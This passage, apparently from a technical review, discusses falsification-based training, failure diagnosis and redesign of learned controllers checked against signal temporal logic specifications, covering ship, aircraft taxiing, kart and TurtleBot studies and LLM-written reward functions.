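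The procedure first runs the expert from initial states spread over a grid and trains the network on the results. A falsifier then looks for runs in which the network violates the specification. The procedure runs the expert again from states along those runs and records its actions. It keeps only one sample per grid cell to prevent the data from clustering, and it gives priority to new cells next to those already covered, which helps the network generalise. It then trains the network on the enlarged dataset.

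The loop ends successfully if the falsifier finds no counterexample. It also ends if the counterexamples pass only through cells that already contain data, which probably means the grid is too coarse. Otherwise it stops after a set number of iterations. The program reports which outcome occurred because each requires a different response.

Dang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated flying robot with two thrusters, which had to move close to a target and stay there. The expert was a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. Six iterations took about two hours on an ordinary computer. The group compared the network with the expert by measuring how much of the range of possible requirements each one failed. After the first iteration, the network failed 2.12 times as much of the range as the expert. The ratio fell to 1.52 after the second and 1.25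 after the fifth.

The network overshot less than the expert after only two iterations, but it never held the robot as close to the target. The method corrects the network only where it violates the specification. If it had treated every departure from the expert as an error, it would have trained away the improvement in overshoot. Unless a person supplies the correct actions, the kart has no such expert, and its designers would have to rely on the reward.

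### Training ships on their own failures

Müller and colleagues rely on the reward in their work on ships, which they first published in October 2025. One ship learns to reach a goal while obeying the collision regulations, and the search controls the other ship. Each training iteration has four steps:

1. The program draws 16 random situations, each with a goal, starting positions for both ships and a type of encounter: crossing, head-on or overtaking.
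2. For each situation, an optimiser searches for movements of the other ship that make the current controller break a rule. It stops at the first violation or after 320 simulations.
3. The 16 resulting scenarios enter a pool of 1,024, where they replace the oldest ones. A scenario enters even if the search found no violation.
4. PPO trains the controller on scenarios drawn at random from the pool.

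Once the pool is full, each new scenario stays in it for 64 iterations. The controller therefore keeps training on failures it may already have corrected, which should help it retain the correction.

Two features keep the search away from useless scenarios. The other ship must obey the regulations itself, so any violation is caused by the controller and not by an impossible situation. The search also uses interface-aware STL to avoid vacuous passes, adding a large penalty to the score of any scenario in which no rule applies. This steers the ships first into an encounter and then toward a violation.

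The group compared three optimisers (CMA-ES, particle swarm and simulated annealing) with ordinary PPO training on random traffic. Each method had ten random seeds and 20 million training steps. The group then tested the finished controllers on 10,000 scenarios with random traffic and 10,000 from the pools the searches produced. The ranges below cover the averages for the three optimisers.

| Test scenarios | Measure | Trained on random traffic | Trained with falsification |
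|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | A rule applied | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Random traffic | Complied when a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Random traffic | Complied, including vacuous passes | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Falsified | A rule applied | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Falsified | Complied when a rule applied | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Falsified | Complied, including vacuous passes | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |

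Training on falsified scenarios mattered much more than the choice among the three optimisers, which did about equally well, but the size of the benefit depends on the measure. In random traffic, compliance in scenarios where a rule applied rose from 78.3% to about 90%. However, the rules also applied more often after training, because a ship's own course affects whether it gets into an encounter. The share of all scenarios with a violation therefore fell only from 4.3% to about 3.5%. On the falsified scenarios, the benefit is clear by either measure, and the share of all these scenarios with a violation fell from 42.4% to about 13%.

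The improvement came with a large drop in how often ships reached their goal. In random traffic, the ships trained without falsification reached it in 75.1% of scenarios, and those trained with falsification in only about 45%. The falsification-trained ships made larger evasive manoeuvres, especially when crossing or overtaking. The reward probably contributes to this. The penalty for breaking a rule is 6 points, while reaching the goal earns 3, and a training pool full of difficult encounters gives the penalty more influence. Reaching the goal was part of the reward but not of the formula, so the search did not target scenarios in which the ship failed to arrive, and checking rule compliance alone would not have revealed the decline.

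The falsified test scenarios may also favour the falsification-trained controllers, since they came from those controllers' own training pools. The group sampled evenly across 30 controllers, so each should have supplied only about 333 of the 10,000 scenarios, too few for memorisation to explain much of the difference. But scenarios from other controllers' pools still resemble the ones each controller trained on, whereas the controllers trained on random traffic had seen few like them. The selection also works against the falsification-trained controllers, because the searches were aimed at finding scenarios that defeat them.

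The amount of simulation is a more serious imbalance. Every method had the same number of training steps, but the searches could use another 5,120 simulated encounters per iteration, while the controllers trained on random traffic got no extra encounters. On the other hand, the group tuned the PPO settings over 90 runs for random traffic and reused them unchanged for falsification, which favours the random-traffic controllers. A useful further comparison would be to run the extra simulations on random scenarios and keep only those in which a rule applies. If a controller trained on these did as well as one trained with falsification, the benefit would come from practising encounters, and the search for violations would be unnecessary.

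## Diagnosing failures and changing the design

Müller and colleagues trained ship controllers on encounters where the controllers had failed, without needing to know why a ship broke a rule. This works only if more practice can fix the problem. If the reward function encourages cutting corners, or the camera cannot detect the road markings, practising the same failures won't help, and a designer has to find the cause first. To do this, the designer groups the violations, guesses what the runs in a group have in common, and runs a test that could prove the guess wrong.

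### From a violation to a cause

A list of failed runs becomes useful once it includes the conditions of each run. The VerifAI toolkit keeps an error table with one row per failed run and one column per condition, such as a car's position or colour. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to find patterns in the table. For numerical columns, principal component analysis finds the combinations of conditions along which the failures vary most and least. For columns with no natural order, such as colour, the toolkit lists the most common values.

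In one example, a car had to change lanes around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search found a crash in which the broken-down vehicle was orange. The car's neural network had not detected the cones in front of that vehicle, so the lane change began too late. A designer can easily test whether the vehicle's colour caused the missed detection by changing it and running the scene again.

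A value that recurs in failed runs is hard to interpret without comparing them with the runs that passed. If it rained in 60% of the failures but also in 60% of all tests, failures were no more likely in rain than in dry weather.

Runs can also fail under the same conditions for different reasons. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real self-driving car on a track where a pedestrian dummy started to cross, hesitated and went on. They first simulated 1,294 versions of the scene, plotted the unsafe ones against the dummy's timing and walking distance, and chose representative versions for the track. Six track runs were unsafe. The group replayed the recordings in a tool that displays the output of each part of the car's software:

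- In one run, the perception software missed the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it.
- In another, the prediction software expected the pedestrian to walk around the car.
- In the other four, the planner alternated between yielding and overtaking.

The collision and one of the planning failures occurred under the same test settings, so a designer who grouped the runs only by test settings would have looked for a single cause for both. The researchers present these causes as hypotheses, because a replay can show that a part worked incorrectly but not that the run would have been safe otherwise. To check this, a designer has to replace the suspected part with something known to be correct and repeat the run.

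The kart's network has no separate parts to replace, but its designers can tell a bad reward from unfinished training. They take one drive that satisfies the formula, perhaps by a human driver, and compute its reward with the same discounting as in training. If a drive that breaks the formula earns more, as the long cut across the dirt did in the invented kart example, the reward is bad. If the good drive earns more, as in the cart-and-pole task of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the network has not yet learned the better behaviour.

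### The TaxiNet study

TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A handwritten steering law converts these estimates into a steering angle. The network learns from labelled images, not from a reward.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes one full round of checking, diagnosing and redesigning TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network without describing its training images, so they did not know in advance where its gaps might be.

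Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many of the tests started it up to 8 metres away, where "always within 1.5 metres" fails immediately, so for those the group used

eventually[0,10] always (distance from centreline ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft then has 10 seconds to reach the centreline and must stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The tests varied its starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain. In about 4,000 random runs, the aircraft satisfied the formula 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

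The group plotted robustness against each condition. The aircraft consistently failed in the early morning, which the group attributed to dim light. It also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along. The airport map shows another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, and the images confirmed that the crossing obscures the centreline and edge markings.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am the aircraft did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Too much light could not explain the worse result under a clear sky at 2 pm, because the aircraft did very well at noon, when the runway was brightest. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow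 much fainter.

They tested this by varying only the time of day, with a clear sky and a fixed aircraft position, first with shadows and then with shadows switched off in the simulator. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon runs with shadows, and the fluctuations disappeared without them. This is much better evidence than the plots, in which several conditions varied at once.

To locate the fault, the researchers repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. All of these runs satisfied the formula. The steering law was good enough when its inputs were correct, so they retrained the network. They made three new training sets, each the same size as the original, and did not change the training settings.

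| Training images | Satisfied the formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions from the whole test range | 82% | 3.9% |
| The whole range, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Covering the whole range of conditions in the training set by itself produced 27 of the 31 percentage points of improvement and removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The shadow experiment explained a failure, but the repair did not require it, because a broad training set includes shadows anyway.

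The diagnosis of the intersection led to a last training set with half of its images from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, up from a fifth. With this set, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. On the rest of the runway it did worse than with the two broader training sets.

Fremont and colleagues report one network for each training set, so luck in training may account for some of the differences. The gap between 82% and 83% could be due to chance in the test runs alone. They also write that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

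### Why training on failures can make a controller worse

The researchers also tried adding images instead of replacing them. They further trained the network that scored 82% on its own images plus 20% more, and chose the extra images in three ways.

| Extra images | Satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
| Random conditions from the whole range | 85% |
| Conditions from a learned model of where the network fails | 82% |
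| The runway intersection only | 73% |

The learned model came from a cross-entropy search of about 1,200 runs. It placed 95% of its starting positions between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, so the search had found the intersection. But images from there helped less than random ones, and adding only intersection images made the aircraft perform worse than before.

The mix of images partly explains this. Training lowers the average error over the whole set, so a condition with more images has more influence on the network's weights. The intersection images came from a 200-metre stretch that supplied about 10% of the original set. The added images raised that share to 25%, but only 10% of the test runs start there. Fixing all of those runs could therefore add only about 10 percentage points, plus a little for aircraft that roll into the intersection from further back, while a slight loss of accuracy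 elsewhere affects the other 90%.

Training on the intersection images may also make the network less accurate on the rest of the runway. The markings it normally relies on are hidden at the intersection, so it can reduce its error there only by using other features of the picture, which may be unreliable elsewhere. The group did not test this explanation.

A run can also fail after the network reads the first image correctly. The researchers took one image from each sampled starting condition, but the network may not make its mistake until ten seconds later. In that case, training on the first image does not correct the mistake.

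A designer who trains on failures should therefore check the new controller on the whole range of conditions as well as on the failures that prompted the change. A check on those failures alone might have made the 73% network look like a success.

### Later work on the same aircraft

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) had more success with retraining on failures. The researchers estimated the set of all states from which TaxiNet would eventually take the aircraft off the runway, and collected images from states in that set. They added these images to the original training data, repeating them often enough to influence training without making the network perform worse where it already did well. One round of retraining shrank the unsafe set by 20%. But on a runway that had supplied none of the extra images, some previously safe states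 became unsafe.

Shadows made little difference in this study. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a run failed here only if the aircraft strayed 10 metres from the centreline. A shadow that pulls the aircraft 2 metres off course breaks Boeing's requirement but not this one. One morning failure occurred because the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state.

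The researchers also found that the network's error on an image did not reliably predict whether a run would fail. Some states with large errors were safe, probably because the steering law compensated for them, while some with small errors led off the runway. It is therefore better to choose training images by the outcome of the whole run than by the size of the error.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, leave the network alone and change the steering law. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which still uses a small version of TaxiNet as a test case, gives that law as

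turn rate = (v / L) · tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ)

where p and θ are the estimated distance from the centreline and heading, v is the speed, and L is a constant. Lin and colleagues assume a limit on the network's errors. For each candidate pair of gains, they compute how close to failure the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the aircraft, and they select the gains that leave the largest margin.

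A short calculation shows that changing the gains can reduce the effect of a constant heading error but not of a constant position error. If the network always places the aircraft 1 metre too far to the right, the aircraft settles 1 metre to the left of the centreline, whatever the gains. If the network always misjudges the heading by the same amount, the aircraft settles off the centreline by 0.44/0.74, or about 0.59, times that error. A larger gain on position reduces this offset but makes the aircraft swing more from side to side.

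This qualifies the earlier diagnosis, because the test with true positions showed only that a perfect network would be enough to remove the failures, not that the network was the only part worth changing.

### Matching the change to the cause

The table pairs some typical findings with the changes they suggest.

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| A run that breaks the rule earns more than one that keeps it | The reward's terms or weights |
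| A run that keeps the rule earns more, but training never finds it | Training length, intermediate rewards or the training algorithm |
| Failures occur under conditions that were rare in training | The training conditions or data |
| Failures persist however much data covers them | The size of the network or what it can observe |
| Runs that people judge to be good fail the formula | The specification |

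The Maryland group changed the reward to address the kart's speeding. Failures can also come from conditions that training missed. In an example from VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues used PPO to train a controller to balance a pole on a cart, then varied the starting position and angle and the mass and length of the pole. The controller failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. If the failures turned out to involve unusually long poles, for instance, the designer could vary the pole's length during training.

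The same toolkit can search for a better learning setup. Dreossi and colleagues varied the training algorithm and the amount of training data for a task in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a steep hill. They reversed the goal of the search, so that a "counterexample" was a setup that produced a successful controller. Each test is a complete training run, which takes a lot of computation. The best setup may have succeeded because of a lucky seed, so a designer should train it again with new seeds before relying on it.

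### Letting a language model revise the reward

Because a reward function is a short piece of code, a language model can write and revise it. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, automated the whole step from failure to redesign for controllers trained with PPO:

```
reward = model writes code from a description of the task
repeat up to 3 times:
    train a controller for 500 episodes
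    measure its success rate and average reward
    stop if the success rate is at least 95%
    diagnose the failure from these measurements
    reward = model revises the code, given the
             measurements and the diagnosis
train a new controller for 3,000 episodes on the final reward
```

The diagnosis uses simple thresholds. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program warns that the controller is collecting reward without completing the task. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward may be too weak to guide learning. A third warning, for stalled progress, requires more than 1,000 episodes, so it cannot occur in these 500-episode trials.

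The main tests used small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the controller has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor also has several steps, in LavaGap the controller has to avoid lava, and FourRooms is a navigation task. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the percentages are average success rates over ten seeds.

| Task | No added reward | Model's first reward | After revision | Reward written by people |
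|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revising the reward helped most on tasks that divide into clear steps. On LavaGap and FourRooms, even the revised reward did worse than no added reward.

In one DoorKey run, the model's first version of the reward code gave 0.2 points for getting the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so carrying it for 25 steps earned a controller as much as opening the door. The controller's success rate was 29%. The model then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for progress across the grid, which raised the rate to 67%. Larger bonuses and more reward for exploration raised it to 78%. The final version dropped the exploration bonuses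 and penalised standing still for too long. It reached 99%, but with six times as much training as the earlier versions.

Under the published thresholds, no automatic warning could have appeared in this run, because the success rate never fell below 20%. The model had only the measurements and a fixed list of common mistakes, which included a warning against rewarding every step. Wang and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that this list accounted for much of the improvement. When the model received only the measurements, DoorKey reached 68.6% and KeyCorridor 11.5%. Adding the fixed list raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. Adding the automatic diagnosis raised them to 97.6% and 86.7%, but ten seeds were too few to establish that this last improvement was real.

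A stricter comparison gave the model the list and a full description of the task's interface before it wrote its first reward.

| Model | Task | First reward | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2% | 94.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5% | 99.6% |
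| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the changes was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons. Diagnosis also had no clear advantage over a simpler method, in which Haiku wrote two rewards, kept the better one and revised it twice using the measurements alone. With the same number of model calls and training episodes, the simpler method reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis, though neither difference was statistically significant.

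Trying several rewards is still worthwhile. Wang and colleagues trained with each of five DoorKey rewards on five seeds and estimated that the choice of reward accounted for 96% of the variation in success, with a plausible range of 66% to 100%. On that task, trying a second reward function is more useful than running a second seed. The language model calls are also cheap. The stricter comparison cost an estimated $9.49 in total.

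A wrong diagnosis can do harm. The group also tried the method on simulated running and hopping robots, whose tasks have no definition of success. The program recorded a success rate of zero alongside a large reward, so it warned of reward hacking in every round, and the model kept removing useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot ended with a score of 525, whereas one trained on its standard reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Replacing the faulty warning with one based on the trend in scores removed the false alarms but did not clearly improve the results. For the kart, the satisfaction rate of each formula would define success, though the thresholds would still need tuning.

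### Refining or weakening the specification

Changing the formula can raise the satisfaction rate without any change in the controller, so the direction of the change matters. A new specification refines the old one if every run that satisfies the new one also satisfies the old one. For example, "always, speed < 85" refines "always, speed < 90". Changing the limit from 90 to 95 weakens the rule, because every run that satisfied the old rule satisfies the new one, and so do some runs that violated the old rule. A rule with a limit of 80 in turns and 100 on straights neither refines nor weakens the original, because it is stricter in turns and looser on straights.

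The change weakened Boeing's requirement. This was reasonable for an aircraft that starts 8 metres from the centreline, but the new formula also allows an aircraft to start on the centreline, drift 5 metres away and return within 10 seconds.

When regulators and designers are separate, designers can strengthen a formula for use in training without asking anyone, since any run that satisfies the stronger formula also satisfies the regulators' version. Weakening a formula changes what a pass means, so regulators should decide whether to do it. They should also evaluate the old controller's traces with the weaker formula. Suppose the old controller satisfied the old formula in 60% of runs and satisfies the weaker one in 75%. If the redesigned controller satisfies the weaker formula in 80%, the redesign contributed only 5 points of the apparent 20-point gain.

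Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, introduce AutoSpec, a program that refines specifications to make them easier to learn. It works on tasks that consist of stages, such as "reach region A, then region B, staying in the safe area throughout". A separate controller learns each stage. If one succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries up to four changes in order:

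1. It shrinks the target region to the part that runs have reached, and removes from the safe area the places where runs were about to fail.
2. It adds a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs.
3. It shrinks the stage's starting region to the part from which runs succeed.
4. It adds a detour through another region that already leads to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that each change is a refinement. This is clear for smaller regions and extra waypoints. The detour is also a refinement, even though it adds a route, because both of its legs must stay within the original stage's safe area. A run that takes the detour therefore still travels safely from the stage's start to its target.

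The guarantee does not ensure that the refined task is possible. A specification that no run can satisfy counts as a refinement of every other specification, because no run can satisfy it while violating the other. AutoSpec therefore has to train a controller on each refinement to see whether it helps. Ambadkar and colleagues add that no method can find a suitable refinement in every case where one exists, because the general problem is undecidable.

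Shrinking the starting region also needs care. If the region is for a stage in the middle of a task, the previous stage has to bring the robot into the smaller region, so the difficulty moves to that stage. If it is for the first stage, the difficult starts are no longer tested. In one experiment where some starting states had no route to the goal, shrinking the region raised the success rate from 40% to 80%. If half the starts had no route and the controller succeeded from 80% of the others, dropping that half would by itself produce this rise. Every successful run would still satisfy the original formula, but the robot would not succeed from any more of the original starts.

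The other changes do not have this problem. In a grid of nine rooms, excluding a blocked part of the target region raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Removing a dangerous passage from the safe area raised it from 30% to 75%, and adding a waypoint on a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. The published algorithm keeps a change only if the new controller exceeds the required success rate, which Ambadkar and colleagues set at 99%. None of these results reaches 99%, so their experiments presumably used a looser rule.

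The largest test used randomly generated grids of 100 rooms. Without AutoSpec, about 20% of attempts succeeded. The main text reports about 60% with AutoSpec, with success rates on the hardest stages rising from below 20% to above 90%. The appendix reports about 50% overall and 50–70% for the most common bottleneck. The overall rate is the product of the success rates of the stages on the best route, and that route has four stages in this test. If three succeed 90% of the time and the bottleneck 50–70%, the overall rate is 36–51%, which fits the appendix better. Either way, AutoSpec more than doubled the success rate and used about 60% more computing time.

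All four changes depend on the runs the learning algorithm produces. On a fixed 100-room task, AutoSpec raised success from nearly zero to about 60% when it worked with DiRL, an algorithm that explores one stage thoroughly before moving on. With LSTS, which spreads its effort over all stages at once, several later stages never succeeded. AutoSpec had no successful runs from which to compute a smaller region or a waypoint, so it reported that it could not refine the specification.

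## Results of a loop run by a regulator and a designer

AutoSpec changes the design automatically after a failed check. In the Maryland loop, people do this work, with a regulator checking the controller and a designer changing it. The group has redesigned two controllers once each, the Mario Kart driver and the controller for the TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. Both then satisfied every rule more often, but the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the check.

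### One check and no redesign

Sakano presented the framework at a conference on uncrewed aircraft in May 2025. The paper's title says that controllers will satisfy their specifications automatically, and Sakano's abstract describes a way to "systematically evaluate and refine" them. The work stopped at evaluation, and someone still had to judge whether the three mined properties were acceptable. In the slides, Sakano suggests talking often with the vehicle's operators to settle how much deviation to accept.

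In October 2025, Maryland Today wrote that the researchers had demonstrated that their simulator can improve safety, although they had not yet published a comparison of a controller before and after a redesign. According to the same article, the long-term aim is to give regulators a way to certify AI in vehicles. The US Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division funds the work. Bucket Costello, who specialises in certifying autonomous systems at Maryland, says officials are risk-averse because they don't really understand how such systems work. According to the University of Maryland's *Improving self-driving vehicles via Mario Kart simulations*, Xu expects regulators to analyse a vehicle's recorded behaviour in simulation first, and to test it in a real car only if the software does well.

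### Two roles

SAFE-SMART followed in November 2025 and became ROVER in 2026. Sakano and colleagues model the regulator as an outside authority who reports the results to a designer. The designer then decides whether to keep, retrain or replace the controller. The research group seems to have filled both roles, so the experiments do not test how the arrangement would work between a company and an agency with different interests.

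Sakano and colleagues argue that STL gives regulators and other experts a common language and lets them oversee a controller without training in formal methods. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) give a reason to doubt this in *STL*. They tried to teach people to judge from STL specifications whether a robot would behave correctly, but participants were right only about 65% of the time. A Maryland regulator has an easier job because a program evaluates the traces, but must still recognise whether a formula expresses the intended rule. The gap in the kart's track formula shows that even people who know STL can miss a mistake.

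### Six rules before and after

In each experiment, the group recorded 100 runs of the controller before the redesign and 100 after it.

| Rule | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Kart: stay on the track | 8% | 99% | 91 |
| Kart: wait to accelerate out of a turn | 87% | 95% | 8 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | 27 |
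| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | 36 |
| Robot: don't linger near an obstacle | 45% | 67% | 22 |

Sakano and colleagues report an average gain of 43.8%, but the six gains in the table average 39.5 points. The difference probably comes from a caption in ROVER that lists the gain on the robot's sharp-turn rule as 53%. Replacing the table's 27 with 53 raises the average to 43.8. The kart's gain on the speed limit is also 53, so someone may have copied the number from the wrong table.

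SAFE-SMART expresses the gains as relative increases, which look largest where the starting rate was lowest, as with the track rule's 1,138%. The paper reports a 16% increase for the kart's turning rule, but that rule's rate rose from 87% to 95%, which is a 9% increase.

Separate rates for each rule also don't show how often a single run keeps all the rules. After the redesign, 17 of the 100 kart drives broke the speed limit, 5 broke the turning rule and 1 broke the track rule. Between 77 and 83 drives therefore broke no rule, depending on how much the violations overlapped. For the retrained robot, the number of runs without a violation could be anywhere from 0 to 36. The group could find the exact numbers by counting the rows of its robustness table that contain no negative values.

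### Redesigning the kart

The first kart controller usually finished its lap in time but rarely stayed on the track. The regulators saw that these goals conflicted and asked for safety to come before lap time. They could not have made this choice from robustness values alone, because those values don't measure which requirement matters more.

The designers added a speeding penalty, raised the penalty for leaving the road, and reduced the reward for finishing quickly. None of the three formulas limits the lap time, so a kart could satisfy all of them by driving very slowly. Müller and colleagues' ships reached their goals much less often after training on rule violations, which is a reason to check task performance as well as rule compliance. Sakano and colleagues report that the retrained kart also kept to its goal significantly better.

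For the track rule, robustness adds no information to the satisfaction rate. Every drive scores about 1 or −19, so if p is the share of drives that pass, the mean is

1 · p − 19 · (1 − p) = 20p − 19

With p at 0.08 this gives −17.4, and with p at 0.99 it gives 0.8. Anyone who knows the satisfaction rate can work out the mean without looking at the traces. The worst value is −19 for both controllers, because each failed at least once.

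The average of the five remaining violations of the turning rule almost equals the worst one, so all five must be about equally bad. Some of the first controller's 13 violations were milder, and the redesign seems to have removed mostly those. A designer planning another round would want to look at the five drives that still break the rule together, since the violations may have a common cause.

### Redesigning the simulated robot

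The robot task comes from a public tutorial by ROBOTIS, the TurtleBot's maker. The robot drives at a constant speed and chooses among five turning rates. In the Maryland version, Sakano and colleagues placed it in a simulated area 5 metres square with a few obstacles and a randomly chosen goal. It receives 24 laser measurements and the goal's direction and distance. The first reward function favoured facing the goal, penalised getting too close to obstacles, and gave a large bonus for success or a large penalty for failure at the end of each episode.

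The first controller took long detours and sometimes hit the outer walls. The designers added a small penalty based on changes in angular acceleration, increased the penalty for being close to obstacles, and continued training the same network.

| Robot rule | Mean robustness before | Mean after | Worst before | Worst after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long, sharp turns | −0.014 | −0.005 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
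| Reach the goal in time | −0.396 | −0.139 | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| Don't linger near an obstacle | 0.021 | 0.101 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

The means here are SAFE-SMART's published figures divided by 100. SAFE-SMART labels those figures "average performance", but its figure for sharp turns is −1.43, while the worst value is −0.03. An average cannot be lower than the lowest value, so the figures must be totals over the 100 runs.

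The worst violation improved only for the goal rule, which is also where robustness adds the most information. The formula tests only whether the robot reached the goal, but the robustness values vary too much to come from a yes-or-no signal. If the program measured the distance to the goal in metres, the first controller's worst run never got closer than 1.65 metres, and the second's got within 0.88. The failures became less severe as well as rarer. The paper also reports that the retrained robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs. Since only 54 runs satisfied the rule, about 33 probably arrived after the 800-step limit.

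The sharp-turn values are harder to interpret. Any turning rate above 0.2 counts as sharp. In the ROBOTIS tutorial, the five turning rates are zero and 0.75 or 1.5 radians per second in either direction. At those rates, every turn is sharp, and the robot can satisfy the rule only by driving straight for a few steps. Every failing run would score −0.55 or lower, because even the slower turn exceeds the limit by 0.55. The worst reported value is −0.03, so the group either changed the rates or recorded turning in another unit. Without knowing which, a regulator cannot tell from −0.03 how sharply the robot turned.

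The new penalty also matches this rule poorly. A robot circling at a constant rate has no angular acceleration, so it receives no penalty, yet it breaks the rule because it never straightens out. The penalty discourages jerky steering, which probably helps, but a penalty on sustained turning would be closer to the requirement. This may be one reason the robot still broke the rule in 64% of runs.

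Sakano and colleagues also give a wrong number when they explain why the designers changed the obstacle penalty. They write that the rule against lingering had a satisfaction rate of 18%, but their table gives 45% for that rule and 18% for the goal rule. If the designers used the wrong number, they adjusted the reward for the best of the three rules and made no change for the second worst. If only the text is wrong, it is still unclear why they didn't change the reward to improve the result for the goal rule.

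### The physical robot

The group then ran both controllers on a real TurtleBot in an enclosure 2.5 metres square, a quarter of the simulated area, and halved the robot's speed to suit the smaller space. The robot started in one corner, with its goal 1 metre ahead and 1 metre to the left. The first controller often failed to reach the goal. The retrained controller succeeded, though the robot turned more often than it had in simulation.

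The physical trial is evidence that the improvement in reaching the goal was not confined to the simulator, at least for one start and one goal. ROVER's abstract also reports that the real robot showed a 27% improvement in smooth navigation, but this figure most likely comes from the simulation, where the gain on the sharp-turn rule was the same size, from 9% to 36%. SAFE-SMART's account of the physical trial gives no satisfaction rates or number of runs, and the extra turning suggests that smoothness transferred least well.

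### The score and the recommendations

Besides the results for each rule, the regulator can send the designer a safety score and a recommendation. The score is

S = w₁ · M₁ + w₂ · M₂ + w₃ · M₃

where each w is a rule's importance weight and each M holds its TRV (total or mean), LRV (worst run) and AVRV (average violation). Because M contains three numbers, so does S, and a designer comparing two controllers can get a different answer from each.

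Sakano and colleagues publish no weights or scores, but part of the score can be calculated from their kart results. With equal weights, the AVRV parts for the track and turning rules add up to −20.56 before the redesign and −21.13 after it. By this measure the kart got worse, even though violations of the two rules fell from 105 to 6. No choice of positive weights would make the measure show an improvement.

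The recommendations have a similar weakness. Sakano and colleagues give three examples of rules a regulator could use:

- If all three summaries are near zero, no action is needed.
- If all three are large and negative, the designer should improve the controller.
- If the worst run is far below the average violation, the designer should study rare but severe failures.

The table applies these to four of the results, using the mean for TRV.

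| Result | Runs that failed | TRV | LRV | AVRV | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kart speed limit, before | 70 | −0.13 | −12 | −11.45 | none of the three fits |
| Kart track rule, before | 92 | −17.4 | −19 | −19 | improve the controller |
| Kart track rule, after | 1 | 0.8 | −19 | −19 | none of the three fits |
| Robot sharp turns, before | 91 | −0.014 | −0.03 | between −0.03 and −0.016 | no action needed |

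Only the track rule before the redesign gets a sensible recommendation. For the speed limit, the cautious drives bring the mean close to zero, so the second rule doesn't apply even though 70% of drives were speeding. The third rule is meant to catch rare, severe events like the single track failure after the redesign, but it cannot apply when only one run fails, because the worst violation then equals the average violation.

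The robot's result is the most worrying because its controller failed in 91% of runs, yet a regulator who took "near zero" literally would recommend no action. All its robustness values are small because the turning signal has a small range. A regulator who interpreted robustness separately for each rule, as Sakano and colleagues advise, might notice that 0.03 is 15% of the 0.2 limit. It would be simpler to check the satisfaction rate first and use robustness only to decide which failures to examine. The designers appear to have done this, since the account of the robot's redesign explains their choices by satisfaction rates.

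### Where the gains came from

The strongest evidence that the redesign worked is the kart's compliance with the speed limit, which rose from 30% to 83%. The original reward favoured fast laps and had no term for speeding, so more training with it would not have rewarded slowing down. The changes to the reward therefore probably caused most of the rise.

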